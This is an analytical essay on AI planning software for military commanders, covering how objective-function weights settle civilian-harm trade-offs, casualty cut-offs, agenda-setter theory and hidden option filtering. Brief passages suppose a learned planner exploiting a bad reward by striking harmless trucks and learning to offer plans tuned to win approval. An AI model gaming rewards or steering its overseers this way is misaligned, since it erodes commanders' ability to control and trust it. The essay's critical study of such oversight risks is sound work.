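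When tools run in sequence, an option that the first one leaves out cannot return unless a person adds it. If each of three tools independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the option that would turn out best, all three will keep it only 73 per cent of the time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that each simulation combined tools from three industry teams. The operators used the same screen for every vendor's software, which made the tools easier to learn but would also make it harder to tell which one had dropped an option.

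Ohlund compares the software to a staff officer who packages options for a general. He wants computers to go through every possible effect so that the Air Force can offer commanders "the highest quality menu of decisions". An air battle manager in MASH said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. This is one participant's estimate, and by July 2026 Ohlund was still describing the results as initial trends. The operators also evaluated the tools, while the developers sat behind them and made changes as they commented. This is a good way to improve software quickly, but a weak test of how it would perform for people who had not helped to build it.

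The Air Force held another DASH round in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading a mixed crew. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement while the crew was working, but gives no viability figures. Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, in which operators have to weigh one loss against another. On such problems, many plans could pass a viability check and still differ in what they sacrifice. A more useful measure would be how many of the human crews' workable plans had a counterpart on the software's list.

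## How the weights in a planning program settle value questions in advance

When several plans would all work, planning software needs some way to rank them. Programs that search for a best plan use an objective function, and the simplest common kind is a weighted sum:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

Here x is a plan and n is the number of criteria. The term v₁(x) is the plan's score on the first criterion, usually between 0 and 1, and w₁ is that criterion's weight, which sets how much it counts. The weights normally add up to 1. V(x) is the plan's total score. After the feasibility check, the program ranks the plan with the highest total first.

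Suppose three plans for silencing the coastal radar have scores for mission effect, own-force safety and civilian protection, in that order. Plan A scores (0.9, 0.6, 0.3), plan B (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) and plan C (0.5, 0.9, 0.8). With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, plan A's total is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.72.

| Weights (mission, own force, civilians) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
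| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 | A |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.67 | B |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | C |

The plans, the enemy and the predictions are the same in every row. If own-force safety keeps a weight of 0.2 and the other two criteria share the remaining 0.8, the program recommends plan A when the weight on mission effect is above about 0.57, plan C when it is below 0.40, and plan B in between. Few people could say whether mission effect deserves 0.56 or 0.58, but the program recommends plan B at 0.56 and plan A, which is by far the worst for civilians, at 0.58.

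### Judgments that come before the weights

If a planning program has no criterion for a concern, that concern in effect has a weight of zero. In Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, a teaching exercise, a fictional commander says he will judge plans by tempo, risk, logistics, political considerations, the enemy's centres of gravity and friendly casualties. He does not name civilian casualties, though they might count as a political consideration. *Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025) advises planners to leave out factors they can't quantify, such as public sentiment, because combat affects them only indirectly. But an indirect effect can still be large, and if the formula omits public sentiment, a plan's score will not reflect the anger it would cause in a city.

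Criteria also need definitions. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), the Pentagon's count left out deaths from airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. A program that used that count to measure civilian harm would record none from those strikes.

Next, the designers have to decide which outcomes score 0 and 1. Suppose 20 expected civilian deaths score 0 and no deaths score 1. Plan A's 0.3 then means 14 expected deaths, plan B's 0.7 means 6 and plan C's 0.8 means 4. If the designers had let 100 deaths score 0 instead, the same plans would score 0.86, 0.94 and 0.96. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which had put plan C first, the totals become 0.80 for A, 0.77 for B and 0.76 for C. Plan A now wins with the same weights, so a commander who checked only the weights would miss the change.

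The time horizon matters too. If the simulation stops at dawn, the program doesn't penalize a plan for destroying the only bridge near the radar, even if the commander's own trucks need that bridge a week later.

The way a program treats uncertainty also settles a value question in advance. Suppose one plan would certainly kill five civilians, while another has a 5 per cent chance of killing 100 and would otherwise kill nobody. The expected number of deaths is five in both cases, so a program that scores plans by expected deaths treats them as equal. A commander might strongly prefer one of them, and reasonable people would disagree about which.

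The weapon-target assignment problem, a classic problem in operations research, shows how even a narrow formula depends on somebody's values. In the textbook version given by Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, the program maximises

Σᵢ aᵢ × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ]

The number of weapons of type j fired at target i is xᵢⱼ, and pᵢⱼ is each one's chance of hitting. The product is the chance that they all miss, so the bracket is the chance of at least one hit. The value of the target, aᵢ, is an input to the formula. Suppose a ship has one missile left, with a 50 per cent chance of hitting a radar and a 90 per cent chance of hitting a bridge. If the radar is worth 10 and the bridge 4, the program assigns the missile to the radar, because 5 is more than 3.6. If the radar is worth 7, the program assigns it to the bridge, because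 3.5 is less than 3.6. A better algorithm would solve larger versions of this problem faster, but it couldn't determine the values of the targets.

*Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) gives each target a "strategic value" and adds the cost of the weapons to the same total, so somebody also has to decide how much target value a missile is worth. The formula in *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) has no term for target value, but that is also a value judgment, because it treats all targets as equally valuable.

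### Compromises that a weighted sum never picks

Suppose only mission effect and civilian protection matter, and plan D scores (1, 0) on them, plan E (0, 1) and plan F (0.45, 0.45). If the weights are w for mission effect and 1 − w for civilian protection, the totals are w for plan D, 1 − w for plan E and 0.45 for plan F. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so plan F always loses to one of the others. But neither of them dominates plan F, because each scores lower than it on one criterion. A commander who considered plan E useless and plan D unacceptable would want plan F, but no choice of weights would rank it first.

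Decision analysts have a partial answer. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard text by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, has the analyst work out each scale with the decision-maker, and the scale need not be a straight line. If moving from no protection to some protection matters more than moving from good to excellent, the scores should reflect that, for example by taking square roots. Plan F's scores then become 0.67 each, and with equal weights it beats the other two plans by 0.67 to 0.5.

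Keeney and Raiffa also set conditions that must hold before scores can be added. Roughly, the amount of mission effect a commander would give up to protect civilians must not depend on how safe her own force is, but in war it may well. She might accept a weaker strike to spare a village if her crews will be out of range by morning, but not if a radar that survived the strike would get them shot down.

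The alternative is to show her the Pareto set, which contains every plan that no other plan dominates. It includes plans A, B and C in the earlier example and plan F in this one. Norkin describes how to trace the set for target value and weapon cost by capping the cost, finding the best plan under the cap, and repeating with different caps. The same method finds plan F if the program requires a civilian protection score of at least 0.4, because plan D is then ruled out and plan F has the most mission effect of the remaining plans.

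Pareto sets can be large, however. If the scores on different criteria were unrelated, a thousand plans would include about 7 undominated ones with two criteria and about 29 with three. The sets can also include plans that nobody wants. Keeping every unit in port, for example, may be undominated because no other plan is as safe. A program that shows only three of the 29 plans therefore needs a rule for choosing them, and if the designer uses a weighted sum, the choice again depends on the weights.

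Weights also matter more once the dominated plans are removed, because if two remaining plans have different scores, each must be better than the other on at least one criterion. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that equal weights often predict outcomes nearly as well as carefully fitted ones, but results of that kind depend heavily on good scores on one criterion tending to accompany good scores on the others.

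### A weight on civilian harm, or a limit

The weights determine how much expected civilian harm a gain in mission effect can offset. On the scale where 20 deaths score 0, the weights that favoured plan A let a gain of 0.1 in mission effect make up for six more expected deaths, because 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.2 × 0.3. A hard limit prevents that trade-off above a set number of expected deaths. If the program discards every plan with more than ten, it rejects plan A and ranks plan B first under the same weights. But a limit alone treats ten expected deaths as no worse than none, so a designer who cares about harm below the limit needs both a limit and a weight.

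For years, American forces used a preset number of this kind, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Defense Daily traces it to a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001, when a military lawyer objected that the four people around him were civilians. Some months later, U.S. Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Peter Gersten, a retired colonel who led the Predator drone operations cell on 7 October, says commanders wanted an objective figure to settle the lawyers' objections. The limit was 30 non-combatant deaths in the 2003 Iraq war. For much of the Obama administration, it was zero for most targets.

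A commander who expected a strike to exceed the cut-off could still carry it out with permission from a higher authority. Gersten recalls waking General Lloyd Austin with a phone call at night to ask permission to go to 15, and says Austin always told him to do what he thought best. By his account, the cut-off changed who took part in the decision but not the result. Planning software that treated the cut-off as a hard limit would be stricter, because it would discard the plan before anyone could ask for permission. To copy the old practice, it would have to send the plan to someone with the authority to approve it.

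The Pentagon dropped the civilian casualty cut-off from its doctrine in 2018 and told Defense Daily that it had been neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, disagrees and says there is strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to fewer civilian casualties. Retired general David Deptula argues that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. The dispute is partly empirical, but it also reflects different views about how much risk to some civilians is worth accepting to protect others.

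Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, rejects the charge that using such values is a war crime, based on what the International Criminal Court's statute requires about a commander's state of mind. This argument defends the people who used such values but doesn't help a designer choose one.

Marc Garlasco, who once worked on targeting at the Pentagon, has a more basic objection, that the military did not compare its predicted civilian deaths with the actual ones. It also applies to a weight, which would multiply the same unreliable prediction. In March 2017, an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were in the building. Neither a strict limit nor a heavy weight would have stopped the strike, because the estimate was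 so wrong.

Good estimates depend on people to collect and check them. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (ProPublica, 2026) describes a programme that placed staff in regional commands to study civilian life in combat zones. Central Command wanted to keep its 16 specialists and warned that cutting them would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of the programme, though the Pentagon may now partly revive it.

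### Asking a commander for her weights

If the formula is to follow the commander's priorities, someone has to find out what they are. Keeney and Raiffa do this by asking about trade-offs. Asking her how important civilians are compared with the mission works poorly, because a weight means something only in relation to a scale. An analyst might instead ask how much mission effect she would give up to reduce expected civilian deaths from 20 to none. If she would give up half of the mission scale, civilian protection should have half the weight of mission effect. With own-force safety at 0.2, the weights are then about 0.53 for mission effect and 0.27 for civilian protection, and plan B ranks first.

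Experiments suggest that people setting weights are bad at allowing for the range of a scale unless the question requires it. If the scale for civilian deaths runs to 100 instead of 20, its weight should become five times as large relative to the others. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people adjusted their weights too little when such ranges changed. Gregory Fischer found in 1995 that the adjustment depended heavily on the method. Weights based on explicit trade-offs responded most to the range, and direct ratings of importance responded least. A designer who surveys officers about "importance" and applies the answers to every mission is therefore using the method that adjusts least for the range.

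The layout of the questionnaire also affects the weights. Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt reported in 1988 that people gave a criterion more total weight when the researchers split it into parts. A form with separate lines for radar damage, speed and surprise, but only one for civilians, would probably favour the mission before anyone answered it. These experiments did not involve commanders choosing strikes, so the size of the effect in a headquarters is uncertain.

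### Weights that nobody wrote down

Some programs learn to rank plans through reinforcement learning instead of using a written formula. Such a program runs many simulated battles and adjusts its own settings to earn more reward. If the designers give it one point for each enemy unit destroyed and take one away for each friendly unit lost, it will learn to trade units one for one and to ignore civilians, although no setting in the finished program is labelled "civilians". Designers also commonly discount later rewards. With a discount of 1 per cent a step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value, so the discount also influences how far ahead the program plans.

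Gallitelli recounts that when the American military rewarded high body counts in Vietnam, units exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors, and cites a study in which only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the count was a good measure of success. A program in training can exploit a bad measure just as thoroughly, for instance by attacking harmless supply trucks if they earn as many points as missile launchers.

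Designers can also train a model on preference data, in which people choose between pairs of plans. The model learns a score r for each plan, and a common formula for the chance that people prefer plan x to plan y is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))). If 73 per cent of officers prefer plan x, its score will be about 1 higher than plan y's. These choices imply weights even though nobody has stated any. Suppose plan A rates 0.2 higher than plan B on mission effect, but 0.1 lower on own-force safety and 0.4 lower on civilian protection. On a weighted-sum view, an officer who prefers plan A acts as if the weighted gain in mission effect were larger than the two weighted losses combined. The model's scores reflect the priorities of the people who made the choices, blended where they disagreed. If none of the pairs included a plan with heavy civilian harm, the model's score for such a plan is an extrapolation.

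Evaluators can estimate some of these hidden weights. They can give the finished system thousands of pairs of plans that differ in known ways, record which plan it ranks higher in each pair, and fit a weighted sum to the results. The fit will be approximate and may fail for unfamiliar plans. Still, it would partly address Gallitelli's warning about opaque systems that leave out moral factors, because it would reveal a weight near zero on civilian protection.

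### Written weights and staff matrices

Defenders of planning software can reply that staffs also use weights, mostly unspoken ones, while anyone with access to a written formula can inspect and dispute it. They can add that staffs already use weighted tables. *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a U.S. Army reference for staffs, calls a decision matrix the best way to present and compare plans. In its method, weights are optional and the commander approves the criteria. Marine Corps University's *6-16 Rank Comparison* teaches a simpler version, in which planners rank the plans on each criterion, add up the ranks and favour the lowest total.

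Army writers know that these matrices can mislead. *ATP 5-0.2-1* warns that one simple scoring method can count a gallon of fuel as equal to a casualty. In a 2016 article in the *Army Chemical Review*, Captain Schropfer gives an example in which plan A ranks first on the most important criterion, plan B ranks first on all the others, and the lower total wins. If the most important criterion has a weight of 6 and the others have a combined weight of 6, the plans tie at 18, and the staff picks plan A because it does better on the most important criterion. If that criterion's weight drops to 5, plan B wins by 16 to 17.

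Schropfer says the largest weight should be at least 1 less than the sum of the others, and treats a higher weight as a mistake. His rule ensures that the lesser criteria can together outweigh the most important one if they all favor the same plan. But a commander might want one criterion to settle the matter, and the rule would prevent that. Brender comes closer to the commander's view. He always ranks risks to the mission above risks to the force and lets the planner decide by how much. He prefers three criteria and mentions making one two or three times as important as another. If a staff compares two plans by rank and gives a mission risk a weight of 3 and the other two criteria 1 each, the mission risk alone decides the result.

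Another method in *ATP 5-0.2-1* gives the worst plan on each criterion 0 and the best 100, and scores the rest in proportion, so the scales depend on which plans are on the list. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the three radar plans get 50, 56 and 50, and plan B wins. If the staff adds a plan that scores (0.5, 0.6, 0), it is no better than plan A on any criterion and clearly worse on two. But it widens the range of scores on civilian protection, so the gap between plans A and B on that criterion counts for less. The totals become 61 for A, 58 for B and 50 for C, and plan A wins because the staff added a plan nobody would choose. Brender says many staffs habitually prepare one plan their commander has directed and two throwaways, so this could happen by accident.

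Software can avoid some of these faults. Its designers can set the scales in advance, and it can quickly repeat the comparison under a thousand sets of weights. It may also apply its estimates more consistently. The Dupuy Institute, which studies the history of combat, points out that American doctrine has no formal method for estimating combat power, so a staff's matrix may rest on guesses.

But the reply depends on someone showing the commander the formula and its scales. Clark and colleagues did not publish the formula behind their figure of merit. Outsiders may have even less to inspect, because the Pentagon's instruction on estimating collateral damage is classified. A learned system may have no written formula to show.

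A staff applies its decision matrix late, after people have discussed a handful of plans. *ATP 5-0.2-1* calls the matrix a starting point for dialogue and tells the staff to remind the commander of its definitions and raw scores. A program may apply its weights earlier, while it is still narrowing the options. If the commander later changes the weights, the program has to search again, because reordering the three plans on her screen will not bring back a fourth that would have scored highest under the new weights.

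Setting weights in advance can still be a sensible policy. Senior leaders can decide how much weight to give civilian harm more calmly than a captain with two minutes to act, and a common standard keeps one unit from accepting risks that its neighbour would refuse. The old casualty cut-offs were also set in advance, but commanders could call a named authority when the number did not fit the case. A planning program could offer much the same flexibility by showing the commander that plan B scores highest for any mission weight between 0.40 and 0.57, and by running a new search if she wants a weight outside that range.

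## The power of whoever writes the list of options

A commander whose planning program has the wrong weights can still refuse every plan it offers. How much that protects her depends on what happens if she refuses. Political scientists studied this problem long before anyone automated military planning.

### The setter model

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local votes on public spending, such as school budgets. An official, called the agenda setter, proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no money at all. Voters approve any budget they like better than the fallback, even if they would prefer a smaller one, so an official who wants to spend more can ask for the largest budget that a majority will accept.

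The reasoning also works for a single commander. Suppose the plans for a mission differ only in how much force they use, on a scale from 0 to 100. Her ideal is 50, and she likes a plan less the further it is from 50. Inaction leaves the level of force at 20, which is 30 points from her ideal, so she prefers anything between 20 and 80 to inaction. A proposer whose own ideal is 75 offers 75. She accepts, because 75 is only 25 points from her ideal. She chose freely and is better off than if she had refused, but the proposer got exactly what he wanted and she did not. If she could amend the proposal, she would change it to 50.

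The worse the fallback, the more she will accept. If she approves a plan whenever it is at least as good as inaction, the results are:

| Inaction leaves | Most force she accepts | Result if the proposer's ideal is 75 | Result if the proposer's ideal is 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 75 | 90 |
| 20 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Romer and Rosenthal draw from this the odd conclusion that voters can be better off if an official may levy some tax without asking them, because rejecting a bad proposal then no longer closes the schools. A commander can get similar protection by having a tolerable default ready before she opens the list. If a standing order to jam the coastal radar from a distance would leave her at 40, no proposer can get her to accept more than 60.

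A longer list does not necessarily help her. If the proposer offers 75, 78 and 5, she still picks 75, but a list of 30, 50 and 70 would give her exactly what she wants.

The model assumes a single vote, no uncertainty about results, and a setter who knows what the voters want. Rosenthal later acknowledged in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Lupia (1992) relaxed one assumption by letting voters be unsure of the setter's aims, which makes credible endorsements useful to them. A commander might similarly rely on an intelligence officer who has no stake in the plan.

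The original paper is also deductive. Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test in Oregon, where a school district could levy, without a vote, an amount based on its 1916 spending plus 6 per cent a year. If they were right, districts that had spent a lot in 1916 should now spend less than otherwise similar districts, because their voters would lose little by rejecting a budget. They were still developing the test when they published.

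### Closed and open agendas

In a legislature, a closed rule lets members vote only yes or no on a proposal, while an open rule lets them amend it. A commander is in effect under a closed rule if she can only approve or refuse the plans on her screen, and under an open rule if she can also move a unit on the map or write her own plan.

The rerun rule in CSBA's wargames falls in between, because players could change their inputs but not the plans. How open it is depends on whether the inputs include what the commander cares about. If she can enter "force near 50" and the software follows the instruction, rerunning it is as good as amending the plan. If she can change only the order of the tasks, she may get 75 again.

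A rerun also takes time. Suppose she has a plan at 75, and the delay would be as bad for her as moving 10 points further from her ideal. The next run will produce either a plan at 50 or another at 75. Rerunning is worth it only if the chance of getting 50 is above 40 per cent, because a 40 per cent chance of a 25-point improvement just offsets the delay. If she thinks the chance is 30 per cent, she should approve the plan at 75, even though she considers it much too forceful and has every right to ask for another. Delay can also make the fallback worse. If inaction would leave her at 10 by the time the new list arrives, she will accept anything up to 90.

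*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves a stronger result for legislatures. If the agenda setter can keep making proposals and adapt each one to what has passed so far, she gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, even when the voters look ahead. The proof requires a condition on preferences that holds when policies can vary in many ways.

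This result does not transfer directly to a single commander. In a legislature, the setter can win successive votes with different majorities, but a single commander with steady preferences can stop when the next proposal is worse than the one she has. The result applies better to a headquarters where one officer approves the targets, another the weapons and a third the routes, because each might accept a change that moves the whole plan further from what the commander wanted.

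### Formal and real authority

Even a commander who is free to change the list of options has to know what to change. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but usually has good reason not to if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

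In one model, a superior and a subordinate both investigate a set of possible projects, and either may fail to learn anything. If the superior learns what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite. If she does not, she approves the subordinate's choice, because at least one project would be very bad for her and she might pick it by accident if she chose for herself.

Suppose a commander's favourite plan is worth 100 to her and having no plan is worth 0. She has time to study the options properly in 20 per cent of cases. In the rest she relies on a staff that finds its own favourite plan 90 per cent of the time, and that plan is worth 70 to her on average. She therefore approves a plan she has not studied in 72 per cent of all cases (0.8 × 0.9), and her average result is 0.2 × 100 + 0.72 × 70 = 70.4. If she refused every plan she had not studied, her average would be 20. Approving unstudied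 plans is the better policy, even though it gives the staff real authority in nearly three-quarters of cases.

If she could study 60 per cent of cases, her average would rise to 60 + 0.36 × 70 = 85.2. Aghion and Tirole identify overload and urgency among the obstacles to studying more cases. Planning software can ease both by saving staff time, or make them worse by sending her more plans to approve. If she receives five times as many plans and has no more time to read them, real authority shifts towards whoever prepares them, even if the rules stay the same.

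Aghion and Tirole add that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the document before getting involved usually have to accept what they are given. A commander who starts thinking about the radar only when three plans appear is in much the same position.

They also describe an exception. A superior who knows that some projects would harm her can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate proves that his proposal is not one of them. For example, a commander who has not studied the plans can still insist on proof that none of the routes crosses a certain village. This works only if she can check the proof, and only for dangers she thinks to ask about.

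### Presidents who asked for other options

Staffs sometimes place the plan they want between one that is obviously too weak and one that is obviously too drastic. The two bad plans make a list with one serious plan look like a choice, but in the setter model they don't change the outcome, because the commander would have accepted 75 on its own.

The 2009 American review of the war in Afghanistan is a well-documented case that comes close to this. *Obligatory Bob Woodward Post* (Logan, 2010) quotes at length from Woodward's reporting in the Washington Post. At the eighth review session, on 11 November, President Obama complained to his military leaders that they had given him only one option. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that they had tried to present a range. But everyone had acknowledged that two of the plans were not close to feasible, and the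 other two were variations on sending 40,000 more troops.

Vice President Biden had worked with General James Cartwright, Mullen's deputy, on another plan, with 20,000 troops and a narrower mission. Mullen did not want to take it to Obama. Cartwright objected that his oath required him to give advice when asked, and Obama, who heard about the plan anyway, ordered Mullen and Defense Secretary Robert Gates to present it. Mullen then used a classified war game to argue against it. Participants said the game was a four-hour seminar without opposing teams, and Obama's representative boycotted it because he believed it was rigged.

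Obama responded by writing a "terms sheet" of what he expected from a plan, according to a discussion in Small Wars Journal (2010). In the setter model's terms, he opened the agenda. Sources disagree about how much he gained. A review in Small Wars Journal concludes that he gave in to his advisers, while Paul Pillar, whom Logan quotes, thinks Obama imposed a compromise that gave the military fewer troops than it wanted.

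The political blog Outside the Beltway, in *Woodward*, is kinder to the commanders and argues that they honestly saw no honourable choice except to continue or withdraw in defeat. They may well have, but their sincerity would not have added options to the list. Romer and Rosenthal make the same point about school superintendents, who may sincerely believe that the community needs a bigger budget. Woodward's account also needs some caution, because officials who talk to a reporter can shape how he tells the story. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Obama's Wars*, a review of his book, notes that he relied on interviews with senior officials and on documents.

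Nuclear planning provides an older case with better records. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) uses declassified documents to describe the war plan that officers explained to President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, in January 1969. The plan had five main options, and as of 1971 even the smallest required about 3,200 bombs and warheads. A president could hold back attacks on certain targets or whole countries, but he could not order a small strike that nobody had planned.

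A bad list of options can lead to inaction as well as to excessive force. A commander who is offered nothing below 95 on the 0 to 100 scale may refuse every option and be left with the fallback. Kissinger warned that a president might be paralysed in a crisis because there was no plan short of an all-out attack.

Kissinger began asking for smaller options almost at once, but at first he got very little. The Joint Chiefs argued that changing the plan would weaken it. After Kissinger visited Strategic Air Command headquarters in March 1970, its commander reported that the briefers had deliberately avoided certain aspects of the plan. Nixon did not sign a directive ordering limited options until January 1974, and the revised war plan took effect in early 1976.

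The military's resistance was only part of the reason. Nixon showed little enthusiasm in 1970 for ordering a study, and a Pentagon study had found that American command centres could not reliably run a limited nuclear war, so asking for limited options would not have made them workable. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option*, Kissinger thought in 1974 that many of the first new options were too timid.

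It can be hard to tell from a list of options whether the writer rigged it. In January 1965, President Johnson's adviser McGeorge Bundy told him that he could either use more military power in Vietnam or negotiate. A teaching page on the memo, *"Fork in the Road" Memo from McGeorge Bundy to President Johnson*, claims that Bundy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara knew Johnson would never consider negotiating. But in the memo itself, Bundy openly says that both men lean towards force and asks for careful study of both courses. The memo could be a rigged choice or honest advice with a stated preference.

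Other options were never developed enough to be rigged. The *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, describes two alternatives that officials could have pursued but nobody developed. One was to build a stronger position elsewhere, possibly in Thailand. The other was a short bombing campaign, followed by a negotiated compromise if it failed.

### Talbert's triage trap

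*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) applies the distinction between bad choices and missing ones to AI. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports U.S. Special Operations Command, argues that in automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, she never sees the other targets because the software has already filtered them out.

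Talbert thinks the two problems need different remedies. Training can teach a commander to doubt a recommendation, but she can doubt plan 2 without learning that there was a plan 4. He therefore wants doctrine to specify when software must show alternatives or uncertainty, and he proposes several safeguards for the people using it.

The remedies overlap more than he suggests. A commander who doubts the whole list can refuse it, rerun the program or ask a colleague what is missing. Obama was shown only variations on one plan and still realised he lacked a choice. Scepticism helps less when a list looks varied, because the commander has no obvious reason to suspect a gap.

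Talbert offers examples rather than measurements, and they support him unevenly. American Patriot missile crews trusted automated classifications and shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but he concedes that they could see the contrary evidence, so that was a case of misjudgment. He also cites reports that the Israeli military's Lavender system narrowed what its reviewers considered. By his account, the alternatives either never reached the reviewers or reached them only nominally, so the case may combine misjudgment with missing options. In reports of Chinese exercises, decoys drew strikes away from real targets. The decoys added false options to the commanders' lists, but Talbert does not establish whether software had removed the true ones.

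Talbert's best example comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI system was monitoring hotel cameras for a man. He left by a side exit, in disguise and with his head down. The system gave that camera feed a lower priority and promoted more confident matches elsewhere. When another sensor suggested that the man had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his walk. The software had pushed the right answer out of view, but the team could recover it because they had kept the footage and had a second sensor. Talbert says the episode illustrates a pattern but does not prove it.

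Every planner leaves options out, so the trap is serious only if commanders would often have chosen a plan the software dropped. Researchers could measure this by restoring one discarded plan to the list in a random half of exercises. If officers chose that plan in 2 per cent of cases, the filter would be working well, but a rate of 30 per cent would mean Talbert was largely right, at least for that program and those missions.

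### A proposer without preferences

A natural objection is that Romer and Rosenthal's model doesn't apply to planning software, because it seems to require that whoever sets the options has an aim. Mullen had a view about Afghanistan, and a school superintendent wants a bigger budget, but a planning program has no aim of its own.

The model requires a proposer that ranks plans differently from the chooser, and a misspecified score is enough to produce one. Suppose a program scores each plan as 1.5x − x²/100, where x is the amount of force, 1.5x represents mission effect, and x²/100 represents the growing risk to friendly forces. This score is highest at x = 75. The commander agrees with both terms but also counts harm to civilians, which she values at −0.5x. Her own score is therefore x − x²/100, which is highest at x = 50.

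The program offers the commander a plan at 75. By her own score, that plan is worth 18.75, doing nothing (at 20) is worth 16, and a plan at 50, which she never saw, is worth 25. She approves the plan at 75 and gains 2.75 over doing nothing, when she could have gained 9. A staff officer who secretly preferred 75 would have produced the same result.

Still, the objection does point to a difference between human and machine proposers. An officer who wants 90 can ask for 80 if he expects the commander to refuse 90. A program that simply lists its highest-scoring plan offers 90 and is refused, so in this respect it has less agenda-setting power than a shrewd officer. That could change if its designers trained it on commanders' past approvals and rewarded it for a high-scoring plan only when the commander accepted it. Even if nobody intended it, the program would then tend to offer about 80, because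 that would earn the most reward.

The software's bias may also be harder to predict. People who know an organisation can usually guess what its staff favours, but an error in a program's score could favour too much force or too little. Rosenthal's warning that the model predicts nothing until someone specifies the setter's preferences therefore matters more when the setter is a program.

### Human staffs and software as proposers

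Human staffs do not reliably offer varied options. Obama's top three military advisers all wanted 40,000 troops, and the alternative plan came from outside the military hierarchy. Software that ranks every plan by one score can produce an equally narrow list.

A second proposer with a different objective helps the commander. Suppose her ideal is 50. If one program offers 75 and another, which puts more weight on civilians, offers 30, she will choose 30, because it is 20 points from her ideal instead of 25. If the two proposers were competing for her approval, both would move towards 50. Running two copies of the same program would not produce these benefits.

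Shared blind spots are a bigger worry with software because many headquarters may use the same program. Suppose 20 headquarters each have their own staff, and each staff has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing a particular good option. On average two will miss it, and the chance that all 20 will is almost zero. If they all use one program that has a 10 per cent chance of missing it, the average is still two, but there is a 10 per cent chance that every headquarters misses it. An enemy who discovered the gap could exploit it everywhere. Real staffs are less independent than this, however, because they learn the same doctrine. And once engineers find a gap in the program, they can close it for all 20 headquarters with one update.

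The historical cases suggest that software would be more responsive than human staff. Kissinger waited five years for a directive, and Obama had to give a direct order to see a plan that already existed. A program can produce a new list in minutes and has no career or service budget to protect. Aghion and Tirole also find that close supervision discourages human subordinates, who put less effort into finding good projects if they expect to be overruled. They may even withhold information that would help their superior overrule them. Rejecting a program's plans does not reduce its effort in this way.

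But a program can respond only to requests that its inputs allow. Cartwright, by contrast, could rethink the mission as well as the number of troops, and an officer can say without being asked that the question is wrong.

With a staff, it is at least clear whom to hold accountable. Mullen and Cartwright could explain what they had offered and why, and Obama could have dismissed either of them. The people who designed a planning program may work for a contractor the commander has never met, and she can't call them into the room before dawn. On the other hand, designers could make the program record every plan it discards and why, which would let an investigator establish exactly which options the commander never saw. Historians of the 2009 review have to rely heavily on what the participants told a reporter.

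## How ranking, framing and scores steer a choice from a list

Even if a commander's list includes every good plan, the way the software displays the plans may influence which one she picks. Psychologists study this by showing people the same options in different ways and comparing their choices. Most of their participants have been students, shoppers or online volunteers. Kodilkar, an Indian colonel, notes in *Human Biases and Errors* that there is much less research on bias in military decisions than in civilian ones.

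### Numbers that act as anchors

Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates too close to a number one has just seen. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

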